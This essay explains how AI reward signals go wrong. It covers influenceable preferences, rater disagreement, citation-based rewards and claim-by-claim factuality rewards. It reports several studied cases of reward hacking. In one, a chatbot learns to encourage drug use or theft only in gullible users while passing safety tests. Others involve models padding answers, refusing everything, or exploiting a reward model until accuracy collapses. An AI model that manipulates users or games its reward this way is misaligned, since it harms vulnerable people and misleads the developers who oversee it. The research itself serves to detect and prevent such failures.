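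In another setting, users talked about problems such as drug use or a temptation to steal. Gullible users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the behavior, while independent users rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage the behavior in those users and to act properly with everyone else. The researchers had written hints of gullibility into those users' backgrounds, which probably made them easier to spot than real people would be. Still, nothing in the method required the model to treat users alike, and a developer looking at typical conversations would have seen excellent advice.

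Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests, which could have given a developer false confidence. Using an AI judge to remove bad conversations from the training data helped somewhat more, although in some settings the model then learned subtler forms of manipulation.

### When the system can change the judge

A false belief does not change the person's standards, so a user who finds out about the missing ticket will withdraw their approval. The problem is harder when a system changes what the person wants, because the new approval is then sincere and well informed.

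Reinforcement learning usually assumes that a fixed rule turns events into rewards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption by adding a variable, $\theta$, for the person's current state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for an event becomes $R_\theta$, so the same event can score well in one state of mind and badly in another. The system's actions can also change the person's state of mind.

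Their simplest example has two states. Bob starts out with no interest in conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his original state. The original Bob scores being shown the theories at −100, and the converted Bob scores it at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0 to either of them, three steps come out like this:

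| Whose scores count | Show theories every time | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +300 | 0 |

Scoring each step by Bob's state of mind at the time gives a total, over $H$ steps, of

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

which is above zero whenever there are more than two steps. A system trained on this total converts Bob, and the longer the period it plans for, the more it gains by doing so. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks work roughly this way, because each click comes from the person the user has become by then. Training on people's verdicts after a conversation is closer to letting the final Bob decide, which favours conversion even over a single step.

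Letting the old self decide can also go badly. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer collects his preferences, the system will keep him one and pull him back if his views start to change. Carroll and colleagues adapt another case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that followed his original preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there while he was miserable.

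The right answer also depends on the story behind the numbers. Suppose the system plays Bob late Beethoven quartets, and he intensely dislikes the first one but loves them after that. The table is identical, yet few people would want the old Bob's scores to prevail. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own example. It means that no formula applied to the scores can separate manipulation from education, so someone has to judge the influence itself.

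They compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count. Each either permits influence that seems objectionable in at least one case or is too cautious to be very useful. The most careful rule they propose allows a system to act only if every version of the person would like the result at least as much as the result of doing nothing. This rule protects Bob from the conspiracy theories but would also keep him from ever hearing a quartet.

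### Does approval count if it survives reflection?

A subjectivist, who thinks that people's own attitudes settle what is good for them, can agree that nearly all of these cases are failures. The story readers and the travellers without tickets would withdraw their approval if they looked more closely or learned the facts. But for the subjectivist, approval that survives reflection is success, however the system won it. Outside influences shape everyone's tastes. If Bob loves the quartets after thinking it over, it would be strange to say his pleasure doesn't count because a recommender system, rather than a friend, introduced him to them.

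This reply uses the most plausible reading of the second premise, in which the target of an evaluative task is considered judgement. On that reading, the short argument's conclusion no longer follows, because developers rarely measure considered judgement. The reward is usually a prediction or a quick click, and it can rise while considered judgement of the output becomes less favourable. A subjectivist therefore has as much reason as anyone else to worry about reward hacking.

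Adapted preferences are a problem for this reply. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. People can similarly stop wanting what they can't have. They may be sincere, and thinking it over may only confirm the new preference, because they judge it by the preferences they now hold.

An AI system could bring about an adaptation of this kind. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables, so the assistant soothes her and helps her order fast food. Alice ends up contented and endorses what the assistant did, though it would have horrified her when she made the original request.

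Some philosophers defend adapted preferences. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many such preferences are rational, and that a person's reflective endorsement separates the good ones from the bad. This is persuasive for a runner who loses the use of a leg and comes to love coaching. It would be insulting to tell her that her new life is second best when she has thought about it and disagrees.

Alice's case differs from the runner's because the assistant's reward depended on Alice's approval, so training selected whatever change in her would produce it. Nobody injured the runner to get her later approval of coaching. Alice would have approved whether the change was good or bad for her, so her approval is very weak evidence that it was good. That holds even if the subjectivist is right about what makes a life go well. A developer who rewards the final verdict anyway will tend to get systems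 that steer people towards whichever preferences are easiest to satisfy.

Alice's health is also a question of fact, which makes her case easy to judge. It is much harder to judge the case of a reader whose taste has narrowed after a year of machine-written stories and who is happy with the change. It isn't clear that anything has gone wrong for that reader, and philosophers who agree about Alice could well disagree about this case.

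### Testing for considered judgement

While this philosophical question remains open, designers can still test whether people's approval of a model's output lasts. The easiest way is to show people the same output some weeks later, without reminding them of their first rating, and ask them to rate it again. Ratings may fall for every model, so comparing models is more informative than looking at one model's drop. If ratings of one model's stories fall from 4.6 to 3.4 while another's fall only from 4.1 to 3.9, the second model's stories are rated higher on reflection despite their lower initial rating.

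The question has to suit the task. A joke is rarely as funny the second time, so it makes more sense to ask whether people are glad they heard it. The sample should include people who have stopped using the product, since they are the most likely to have changed their minds.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that it would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Delayed ratings would probably have helped with flattery that users tire of. But using them as a training reward has the weakness shown in Bob's case, since a system can gain more by changing the person when the period is longer. A developer who trains on delayed ratings should also keep a separate check that is never used in training.

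Labeling advice as AI-written is not much of a safeguard against flattery. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the advice they read came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but flattery had no measurably weaker effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

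That label disclosed the source of the advice but not the method. A more thorough version would tell people that the chatbot sides with most users who describe a quarrel, then show them its response to the other person's account. If it tells both sisters that they were right, many users would presumably think less of its support. An explanation can spoil people's enjoyment without showing that anything was wrong, as when they learn how a conjuring trick works. It is therefore more useful to ask whether people object to the method once they know it.

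Neither re-rating nor disclosure would help much with Alice, who is still content a year later and doesn't mind how she got there. To detect changes like hers, a developer needs to compare her with people the system hasn't influenced. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing a person's preferences with what they would have become if the system had done nothing, and an experiment can approximate that comparison. The developer gives the model to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers for several months. Both halves then judge the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. If only the people who used the model prefer its answers, using it has changed their standards.

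The experiment can't show whether the change was an improvement. Music lessons also change how people hear things. But the developer can describe the change to the volunteers who didn't use the model and ask whether they would choose it. Many people would choose music lessons, but if most of the volunteers would refuse what happened to Alice, her contentment shouldn't count in the assistant's favour. The comparison will become harder as AI systems spread, because fewer people will have avoided their influence.

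Averages can also hide harm to the people who most need protecting. If a model manipulates only 2% of its users, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. A sample of 300 would almost certainly include some, but only about six, too few to move the average noticeably. Developers would do better to recruit extra volunteers who already rely heavily on the chatbot for advice, and to read the conversations of the people whose judgement changed most.

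## How to tell which kind of task one has

A developer who collects ratings for a new task needs to know whether the ratings are evidence about a fact or the standard of success itself. It can help to check whether independent raters agree and whether some later observation would settle who was right. Neither test is enough alone, because people can agree on a factual error as easily as on whether a joke is funny, and some facts are never discovered.

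### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement can look impressive when it is mostly luck. Suppose two raters each approve 80% of a model's answers and give the same verdict on 74% of them. If they had approved answers at random at those rates, both would have approved 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both would have rejected 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would have agreed on 68% anyway. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of rater agreement, corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance,

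$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.74 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.19$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If each rater had approved half the answers, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 74% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.48.

A low kappa doesn't show why people disagree. Suppose two raters disagree about a reply to a parent whose child has a fever. One may have misread the dose, or may not know that aspirin can be dangerous for children. The parent may not have given the child's age, so the raters pictured different patients. Or both raters may understand everything and still disagree about whether to comfort a frightened parent before listing the risks. Only this last disagreement, over what matters, is a sign of an evaluative task. A second reading, a paediatrician or a clearer question could resolve the others.

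### Why raters disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes in two collections of human preferences, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, they report values of 0.268 and 0.389. Raters preferred different answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers had set aside cases with only slight preferences. The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and recorded the causes, allowing more than one for each. Leaving out arguments about when a model should refuse a request, the main causes were:

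| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between raters reflect individual preferences, not mistakes. This is a good reason not to dismiss every dissenting rating as noise, but it probably overstates the role of taste. In one of their examples, someone has overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and wants an explanation, and only one of the two answers mentions the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics. Raters who prefer the plainer answer may be guessing that the person isn't a physicist. If the person had said so, the raters might have agreed.

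A developer can test for this by adding the missing detail and collecting new ratings. *Good Benchmarks* recommends a similar test when a task's author and reviewer argue about whether the instructions leave something out. They can add the disputed information and see whether the task becomes easy.

Sorting the causes of disagreement itself takes judgement. When three of the researchers independently labelled the same disagreements, they agreed with a kappa of only about 0.59.

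An earlier experiment, *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018), tested which disagreements people can resolve through discussion. It recruited 316 online workers for two tasks, deciding whether an Amazon review was sarcastic and deciding whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. Small groups with at least one dissenter discussed each disputed case in writing. Each worker then privately chose a label again or marked the case "irresolvable". Groups were less likely to reach agreement when more of their members attributed the disagreement to personal taste, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence. Which task they were doing made no significant difference.

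The researchers had chosen sarcasm detection as their subjective task, and they took the workers' greater disagreement about it as confirmation that it was subjective. But unless the label is supposed to record how a review strikes its readers, whether the review is sarcastic depends on what the writer meant. That makes the task hard to verify rather than a matter of taste, and the workers disagreed partly because they couldn't ask the writer.

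### Confident verdicts on research proposals

People have nearly every reason to disagree about research proposals. In August 2026, the AI developer Anthropic released a benchmark that tests whether models can predict which proposals experienced researchers prefer. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) explain in *TASTE* that they had to use human judgement as the ground truth, so they looked for cases on which people agree.

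Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, in sets of three that answered the same prompt. Four researchers independently scored each set on a scale from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements for about an hour per five sets. Each researcher could then revise their scores.

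Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. They left out ties, so guessing would give about 50% agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The headline improvement, from 53% to 68%, compares all verdicts before discussion with only the confident ones afterwards. With chance at 50%, those figures correspond to kappas of about 0.06 and 0.36. Agreement across all verdicts didn't rise. Discussion seems to have made confidence a better guide to which verdicts other researchers would share, since agreement on confident verdicts rose from 59% to 68%. But each of those figures is based on only about 60 or 70 comparisons, so the rise could easily be chance.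 Averaging the confident researchers' first scores with their partners' gave 57%, so if the rise is real, it came from the conversation and not merely from combining two opinions.

The finished benchmark keeps pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. It also limits how often any proposal can appear. That leaves 92 pairs, and Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers agree on them 77% of the time. For many of these pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate combines scores from different people. On the 50 pairs that allowed a direct comparison, researchers agreed 83% of the time. The best AI model, Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

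### What filtering for agreement leaves out

The filtering removes most of the decisions that reviewers face. For proposals answering the same prompt, the researchers made 285 usable comparisons after discussion. Of these, 58 came from strongly confident researchers, and only 18 of those also had a two-point gap. A funder choosing among several decent proposals needs help with comparisons like the other 267, and a model could get every clear case right and still be useless for them.

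Confident people also have more influence on the labels. One researcher supplied 38 of the benchmark's 92 labels, another 27, and four of the ten supplied none. The others helped check the labels, but a model that learned this benchmark well could mostly be learning those two researchers' preferences.

Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 37% of cases, the cause was a misreading, confusing text, ignorance of earlier work, or uncertainty about how closely a proposal had to answer its prompt. Filtering out these disagreements is sensible. In another 23%, the researchers made different predictions, for example about whether a technique would work in new settings. An experiment could settle these factual disagreements.

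Only the 21% of cases in which researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently look like differences in values. Some of those may actually be disagreements about forecasts, since a researcher may call a project important because they expect a danger to appear in future models. The remaining cases had miscellaneous causes. Dropping the unsettled forecasts and the real differences in values along with the mistakes makes research judgement look more settled than it is.

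The 77% may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers justified their filters by showing that the filters raised agreement in the same data. Agreement was much lower when they collected ratings on 24 more prompts, though they had generated those proposals differently and only four of the ten researchers took part.

Such a filter doesn't remove mistakes that the researchers share. If all ten overrated a fashionable technique, they would confidently prefer proposals that used it, and those pairs would easily qualify.

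### Does talking produce truth or conformity?

Two people who talk until they agree may have found the right answer, or one may have given way. The comparison between pairs in TASTE is a good partial safeguard. If Ana adopts Ben's opinion to be polite, she will agree more with Ben, but that gives her no reason to agree more with Carla and Dev, who discussed the proposal separately. However, the two pairs might still agree with each other because both repeat the same popular argument, whether or not it is sound.

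Schaekermann and colleagues had the correct labels for 25 of the sentences about places, so they could check the workers' answers to those. Workers who had discussed the cases were more accurate than those who had only reconsidered them alone or had only seen how others voted. Those comparison groups were small, with about 25 people each, but the result shows that discussion can do more than spread the majority's opinion.

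The researchers also report that their method discouraged groupthink. Groups that split two against one ended up agreeing on the majority's original answer about half the time. But the other half included cases left unresolved, so the test can't show that lone dissenters persuaded the majority as often as the majority persuaded them.

Among groups that reached agreement, those whose members thought the case needed more expertise were more likely to settle on the wrong answer. Discussion can only spread knowledge that someone in the group already has. It helps to record what changed each person's mind, because anyone can confirm a correction like "I missed the second paragraph", whereas "You've persuaded me that the method will work on larger models" is still a forecast, and both people could be wrong.

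### What would change every competent judge's mind?

The other test is outcome resolvability. For a given output, a developer asks what observation would change the mind of every competent judge who had judged it wrongly, and when that observation would arrive. Strong sales don't settle whether a novel is good, because even if they persuade some critics, others could accept the figures and reasonably keep their opinion.

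Forecasts are the easiest case because they can be checked on a known date. But a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability forecast was good. If a model predicts a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good. It should rain on about seventy of a hundred days with that forecast, so a developer needs to score many forecasts together.

A strategy memo can be only partly checked against later events. Suppose a memo recommends that a company enter a new market and predicts first-year sales. A year later, anyone can compare the prediction with the accounts. But if the venture loses money, the memo's defenders can say that staying out would have been worse, and nobody can check that because the company went in. A developer can make memos easier to check by requiring dated predictions, although a model rewarded for their accuracy may learn to make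 only safe ones.

Testing a research idea requires running an experiment, which may take months, and the result shows only whether the idea worked. It may take a decade to learn whether the idea was worth those months, because that depends partly on what later researchers build on it.

### Citations as a reward for scientific taste

Citation counts look like a way around this wait, because databases already record them for millions of papers and nobody has to hire a rater. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used them to train a model to judge research. It defines scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and it measures a paper's impact by its expected total citations.

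They built about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date. The model read both titles and abstracts and received a reward of 1 for picking the more cited paper. In testing, it got credit only if it picked the right paper with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. The most accurate version improved from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 Thinking at 81.6%. It did equally well on papers published after the training data ended.

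The model's judgement also carried over to other measures. Its accuracy rose from 76.8% to 88.5% at predicting which of two conference submissions got better review scores, and from 78.1% to 86.3% at predicting which of two papers attracted more online attention. The model has evidently learned something that reviewers value. But a fashionable topic can raise a paper's review scores, citations and online attention, so these results don't establish that the model recognises good science.

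Counting citations settles which paper received more of them, but it wouldn't change every competent judge's mind about which paper was better, because scientists also cite convenient surveys, standard software and flawed papers they want to refute. Tong and colleagues appeal to Hume's idea that a standard of taste comes from the joint verdict of qualified judges, but nobody checks whether the people citing a paper have the qualities Hume required. Citations are better described as delayed approval from a very large, unselected panel. They are probably more informative than a quick rating, since many authors cite work they have used. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations can miss papers whose influence comes late.

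Tong and colleagues then used a small version of the judge to compute the reward for a second model, which proposes follow-up ideas to existing papers. Each idea's reward was the share of rival ideas that the judge ranked below it. A panel of three AI models picked the trained model's ideas over those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. The figure was 73.0% when the reward came from a model that had not been trained on citations, so the citation data account for only part of the gain.

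Nobody ran the proposed experiments, and an unpublished idea has no citations. The judge's scores could therefore no longer be checked against citations, just when training rewarded the second model for exploiting the judge's errors. That model could have learned to write abstracts that merely sound like those of highly cited papers.

### Using both tests together

Agreement and resolvability give four combinations:

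| | Some observation would settle it | No observation would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| **Judges agree** | Shared knowledge or shared error, such as nineteenth-century physicists' belief in the aether | Shared taste, such as a joke that its whole audience enjoys |
| **Judges disagree** | An open question, such as whether a new training method will work on larger models | Divided tastes or values, such as whether the sickest patients should get intensive-care beds first |

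High agreement among judges does not show which kind of task a developer has. A survey of physicists in 1880 would have found high agreement that the aether existed, just as a survey of an audience might find high agreement that a joke was funny. The audience's agreement settles whether the joke succeeded, but the physicists were wrong. A developer who looked only at agreement would have had no reason to keep looking for a better way to check the physicists' answer.

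Low agreement is just as ambiguous, because it can occur with both kinds of task. People who disagree about the training method can test their forecasts by trying it, but no such test would settle a disagreement about the hospital beds.

Resolvability alone is also misleading, because the right-hand column can include questions of fact. Suppose a patient takes a drug and recovers. Whether that patient would have recovered without it has a factual answer, but nobody can observe it. In such cases, the developer still has to ask whether every suitable judge could be mistaken, as all the patient's doctors could be about the drug.

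### Diagnosing one task

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to write memos advising a town library on whether to open on Sundays.

1. Define success and say for whom. Here, a good memo recommends what would be best for the town's residents, which may differ from what the head librarian would enjoy reading.

2. Ask suitable judges to rate the same memos separately, giving their reasons and their confidence, and calculate kappa. Suppose two experienced librarians each approve 30 of 50 memos and agree on 32. Chance agreement is 52%, so an observed agreement of 64% gives a kappa of 0.25.

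3. Sort the disagreements by cause and repair what can be repaired. Perhaps the instructions didn't say whether the library could afford more staff. The developer adds the budget and collects new ratings. If the librarians still approve 30 memos each but now agree on 40, kappa rises to about 0.58.

4. Bring in more judges, let them discuss the remaining disagreements in pairs, and compare verdicts between pairs. A judge who learns that no buses run on Sundays has a better reason to change their mind than one who defers to a senior colleague.

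5. Ask what observation would settle each remaining disagreement, and when. Do the same for some memos that everybody approved. All the judges may be assuming that Sunday opening would attract new readers, when it might only move regular visitors from Saturday. A three-month trial could show which, using the library's card records.

6. If no observation would settle a disagreement, ask whether every suitable judge could be mistaken. Suppose the library can open on Sundays only by closing on Tuesday evenings, when a pensioners' club meets. Judges who accept the same attendance figures may still disagree about whether the club matters more than readers who work all week. If nothing factual remains in dispute, this part of the task is evaluative, and the people of the town have a better claim to decide it than the librarians who rated the memos.

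## Splitting a mixed task into checkable claims and a matter of judgement

A trial could answer one question in the library's memo, whether Sunday opening attracts new readers, but whose evening matters more is a matter of judgement. Most requests for advice contain both kinds of question. If raters give the whole answer one score, a pleasant tone can make up for a factual error, so some developers score the checkable claims and the judgement separately.

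Suppose a patient asks an AI model for help choosing between an operation and a course of tablets. The reply will make claims about success rates, side effects and the tablets' interactions with other drugs. It will also weigh these against each other, in a tone that may or may not suit a frightened person.

### The procedure

The first step is to turn the reply into a list of short claims that someone could check without reading the rest. A language model usually does this. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, describes typical rules: put one fact in each claim, replace pronouns with names, and delete repeats. "The tablets are cheap, but they can cause dizziness" becomes two claims. "It's natural to feel worried" contains nothing to check, so it stays off the list.

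Next, a checker compares each claim with trusted sources. Baichuan's checker searches clinical guidelines and similar material, then labels the claim supported, refuted or uncertain. The third label matters because failing to find evidence for a claim doesn't refute it. To save time, the system reuses old verdicts for claims with nearly the same meaning, which cuts outside searches by about 85%. The Baichuan team acknowledge that this can treat two claims with slightly different doses as equivalent, and such a difference could harm a patient.

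The developer then marks the critical claims, those on which the answer depends. Giving the wrong opening hours for the clinic would not change the patient's choice between treatments, but wrongly saying that the tablets are safe with her blood thinner might. The developer also needs a list of facts that any adequate reply must include, because checking the claims in a reply won't show that it failed to mention the blood thinner.

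The evaluative residue is the part left to judge once every checkable claim has been checked. The developer corrects any minor errors or points them out to the raters, then asks the raters to treat the facts as settled. The raters can then focus on questions such as whether the reply gives enough weight to the patient's dread of surgery. If a critical claim has failed, there is little point in asking raters to judge the reply, because the advice would have to change anyway.

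In the talk *Ending AI Slop* (AI Engineer, 2026), Thais Castello Branco, who runs a company that supplies training data on taste, proposes splitting design work similarly, by verifying properties such as alignment and leaving style and creativity to experts. She would look for an error when two designers disagree about alignment, but keep both opinions when they disagree about style. She reports no results from training a model this way, but her rule for handling disagreements is a good one for medical advice too.

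### Claim-by-claim scores as a reward

*FActScore* (2023) introduced an influential way to score long answers by their claims. It splits a text into atomic facts, each containing one piece of information, and calculates the share that a chosen knowledge source supports. If the text contains $T$ atomic facts and the source supports $F$ of them, the score is

$$\frac{F}{T}$$

A biography with 20 atomic facts, of which the source supports 15, scores 0.75.

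The score depends on the text and on the source used to check it. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rechecked the claims in AI-written biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. The share of supported claims fell by about twenty percentage points for models that gave long answers. Many of the claims that lost support may well have been true but missing from the article.

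In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used a scoring method called VeriScore as a training reward. VeriScore extracts only the claims that someone could verify and checks them by web search. Scoring an answer originally took about two minutes, too slow for training, so the researchers ran the steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, with this reward, the share of its claims that passed VeriScore's check rose from 45.0% to 68.1% across six tests.

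### Fewer, safer and less relevant claims

A model can raise the share of its claims that are correct by making fewer mistakes or by saying less. An answer with one safe, correct claim scores 100%, while an answer with 45 correct claims out of 50 scores 90%. *FActScore* acknowledges that it measures only this share, called precision, and not recall, the share of the relevant facts that the answer includes.

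Training can easily produce this effect. Before using reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues had the model write ten answers to each question and trained it to copy the one with the highest precision. Precision rose by 10.9 points, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Amatya and colleagues found a more extreme case when they retrained a model with FAITH, a method whose rewards suit short factual questions. When asked for biographies, the model averaged 0.6 claims per answer, yet it had the highest precision of the six models they compared.

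Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance can go wrong too. KnowRL, another method they tested, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth more than declining only when

$$2p - (1-p) > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

A weak model is rarely that sure, so it gets the most reward by always declining to answer. In Amatya and colleagues' tests, training collapsed into refusals when they used the published learning rate or skipped preliminary training on example answers.

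To counter thin answers, Chen and colleagues added two terms to the reward. If an answer makes $T$ claims and VeriScore supports $F$ of them, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{I}[\text{judge prefers the answer}]$$

The first term is precision, except that the extra 1 slightly favours longer answers: one supported claim out of one earns 0.5, and fifty out of fifty earn 0.98. The second rewards detail. For the third, an AI judge compares the answer with one from the original model, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the judge prefers the new answer and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers tried different combinations, using a separate judge, GPT-4o, for the final comparison:

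| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | GPT-4o preferred it to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

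Rewarding detail without the judge produced the best factual scores and the least useful answers, because the model had learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the judge largely fixed this, and the researchers' main model had no separate reward for detail. They didn't have people check the results, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer.

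Amatya and colleagues later trained the same base model with each of five factuality methods, including this one. None of the resulting models did substantially better than the base model on their common tests. This is only weak evidence against Chen and colleagues' method, because they ran a tenth of its training steps and updated only a small set of added parameters. They also found that the method's reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant "filler" claims, so it can clearly be exploited. Filler appeared in 36% of the biographies from the model they trained with this method, but other models that gave long answers had similar or higher rates, so the short run doesn't show that training exploited the reward. Chen and colleagues' own comparison is better evidence that it did.

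Other researchers reward coverage directly. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a checklist of facts, so leaving facts out lowers the reward. *G-CARL* (2026), a method for explaining medical reports to patients, combines precision and coverage with a harmonic mean, which stays low unless both are high. A reply whose only claim is correct but covers a tenth of what the patient needs has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.1. The ordinary average of the two is 0.55, but the harmonic mean is 0.18.

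### Combining facts and judgement

In Chen and colleagues' main reward, winning the judge's comparison adds 0.1, about as much as a ten-point gain in precision. An answer can therefore make up for some false claims by winning the comparison. Any weighted sum of the two allows this, and with other weights a win can offset many more false claims.

Suppose two replies to the patient each make ten claims. In the first, nine are right, and raters give its judgement and tone 0.8 out of 1. In the second, only seven are right, but it is so warm and well written that raters give it a perfect 1.0. With equal weights, the scores are

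$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.85$$

$$0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 1.0 = 0.85$$

The second reply's higher judgement score makes up for its two extra errors, so training would push the model towards both replies equally. Putting more weight on facts only increases the gain in judgement needed to offset an error. With weights of 0.8 for facts and 0.2 for judgement, the first reply scores 0.88 and the second 0.76, but a reply could still make up for one wrong claim in ten by raising its judgement score by 0.4.

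A gate prevents this exchange for the claims that matter most. If any critical claim is wrong, the reply gets 0 however much raters like it. Otherwise, it gets the weighted sum. Suppose the first reply's only error is the clinic's opening hours, while the second wrongly says that the tablets are safe with the patient's blood thinner:

| Rule | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.85 | 0.85 |
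| Facts multiplied by judgement | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Gate on critical claims, then equal-weight sum | 0.85 | 0 |

Multiplying the scores barely separates the replies. A gate that requires some share of the claims to be correct, say 80%, would reject the second reply, but it would pass a reply that got 19 of 20 claims right and was wrong only about the blood thinner. The gate has to depend on which claims are wrong as well as how many.

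Gates make a checker's mistakes more serious, because wrongly rejecting one critical claim removes the whole reward. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently, a perfect reply with five critical claims has a 23% chance of getting no reward. Wrong rejections may be common. Amatya and colleagues had two people independently label 300 claims. On the claims where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A developer could have a person review rejected or uncertain critical claims before applying the gate, which costs much less than having a person check everything.

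A strict gate can also fail every reply to a prompt, so all the replies get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### Confining the reward model's score

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Hybrid Reinforcement* with HERO, a method they first released in October 2025. HERO combines a pass or fail from a rule-based checker with a finer score from a reward model. The reward model can rank answers within the passing and failing groups, but it can't move an answer from one group's score range into the other's.

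For each prompt, HERO rescales the reward model's scores separately in each group, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If $s$ is the rescaled score, the reward is

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha s & \text{if the answer fails the check} \\ 1-\beta + 2\beta s & \text{if it passes} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both set to 0.05, failing answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and passing answers get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. The two ranges don't overlap if $\alpha + \beta$ is less than 1. HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

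The two scorers make different mistakes. On 750 answers to awkwardly formatted mathematics problems, one rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but only 68.4% of right ones. At its most lenient setting, the reward model accepted 91.7% of right answers and 46.4% of wrong ones. If the checker rejects a right answer, HERO can still rank it above the wrong ones in the failing group.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on three sets of problems. On two tests with answers that are hard for a program to match, the average scores were:

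| Training problems | Reward model only | Checker only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Half of each | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

With HERO, a second, weaker model scored about 2 to 4 points higher than with the better of the two single rewards. But some of HERO's advantage came from the rule-based checker's weakness. When Tao and colleagues trained the Qwen model on the easy problems with a language model as the checker, it scored 62.5, compared with 57.1 with the rule-based checker and 66.3 with HERO.

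They also tried weighted sums of the two scores. On one of the hard tests, these scored between 60.2 and 61.4, about the same as the checker alone (61.0), while HERO scored 73.2. Using only the reward model was riskier. In one run on hard-to-check problems, the average reward rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps, but accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% to below 20% between steps 50 and 100. By step 150, it was almost zero.

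HERO doesn't remove this risk when every answer fails. Suppose four wrong answers get rescaled scores of 1, 1/3, 0 and 0. Their rewards all lie between −0.05 and 0.05, but the usual GRPO update divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. The top answer gets an advantage of about +1.63, almost as much as the +1.73 for a single right answer among three wrong ones. On those prompts, what the model learns depends only on the reward model. This was a benefit in Tao and colleagues' experiments, because ranking the failing answers helped more than ranking the passing ones. Relying on the reward model in this way would probably be much less safe if it mostly measured charm.

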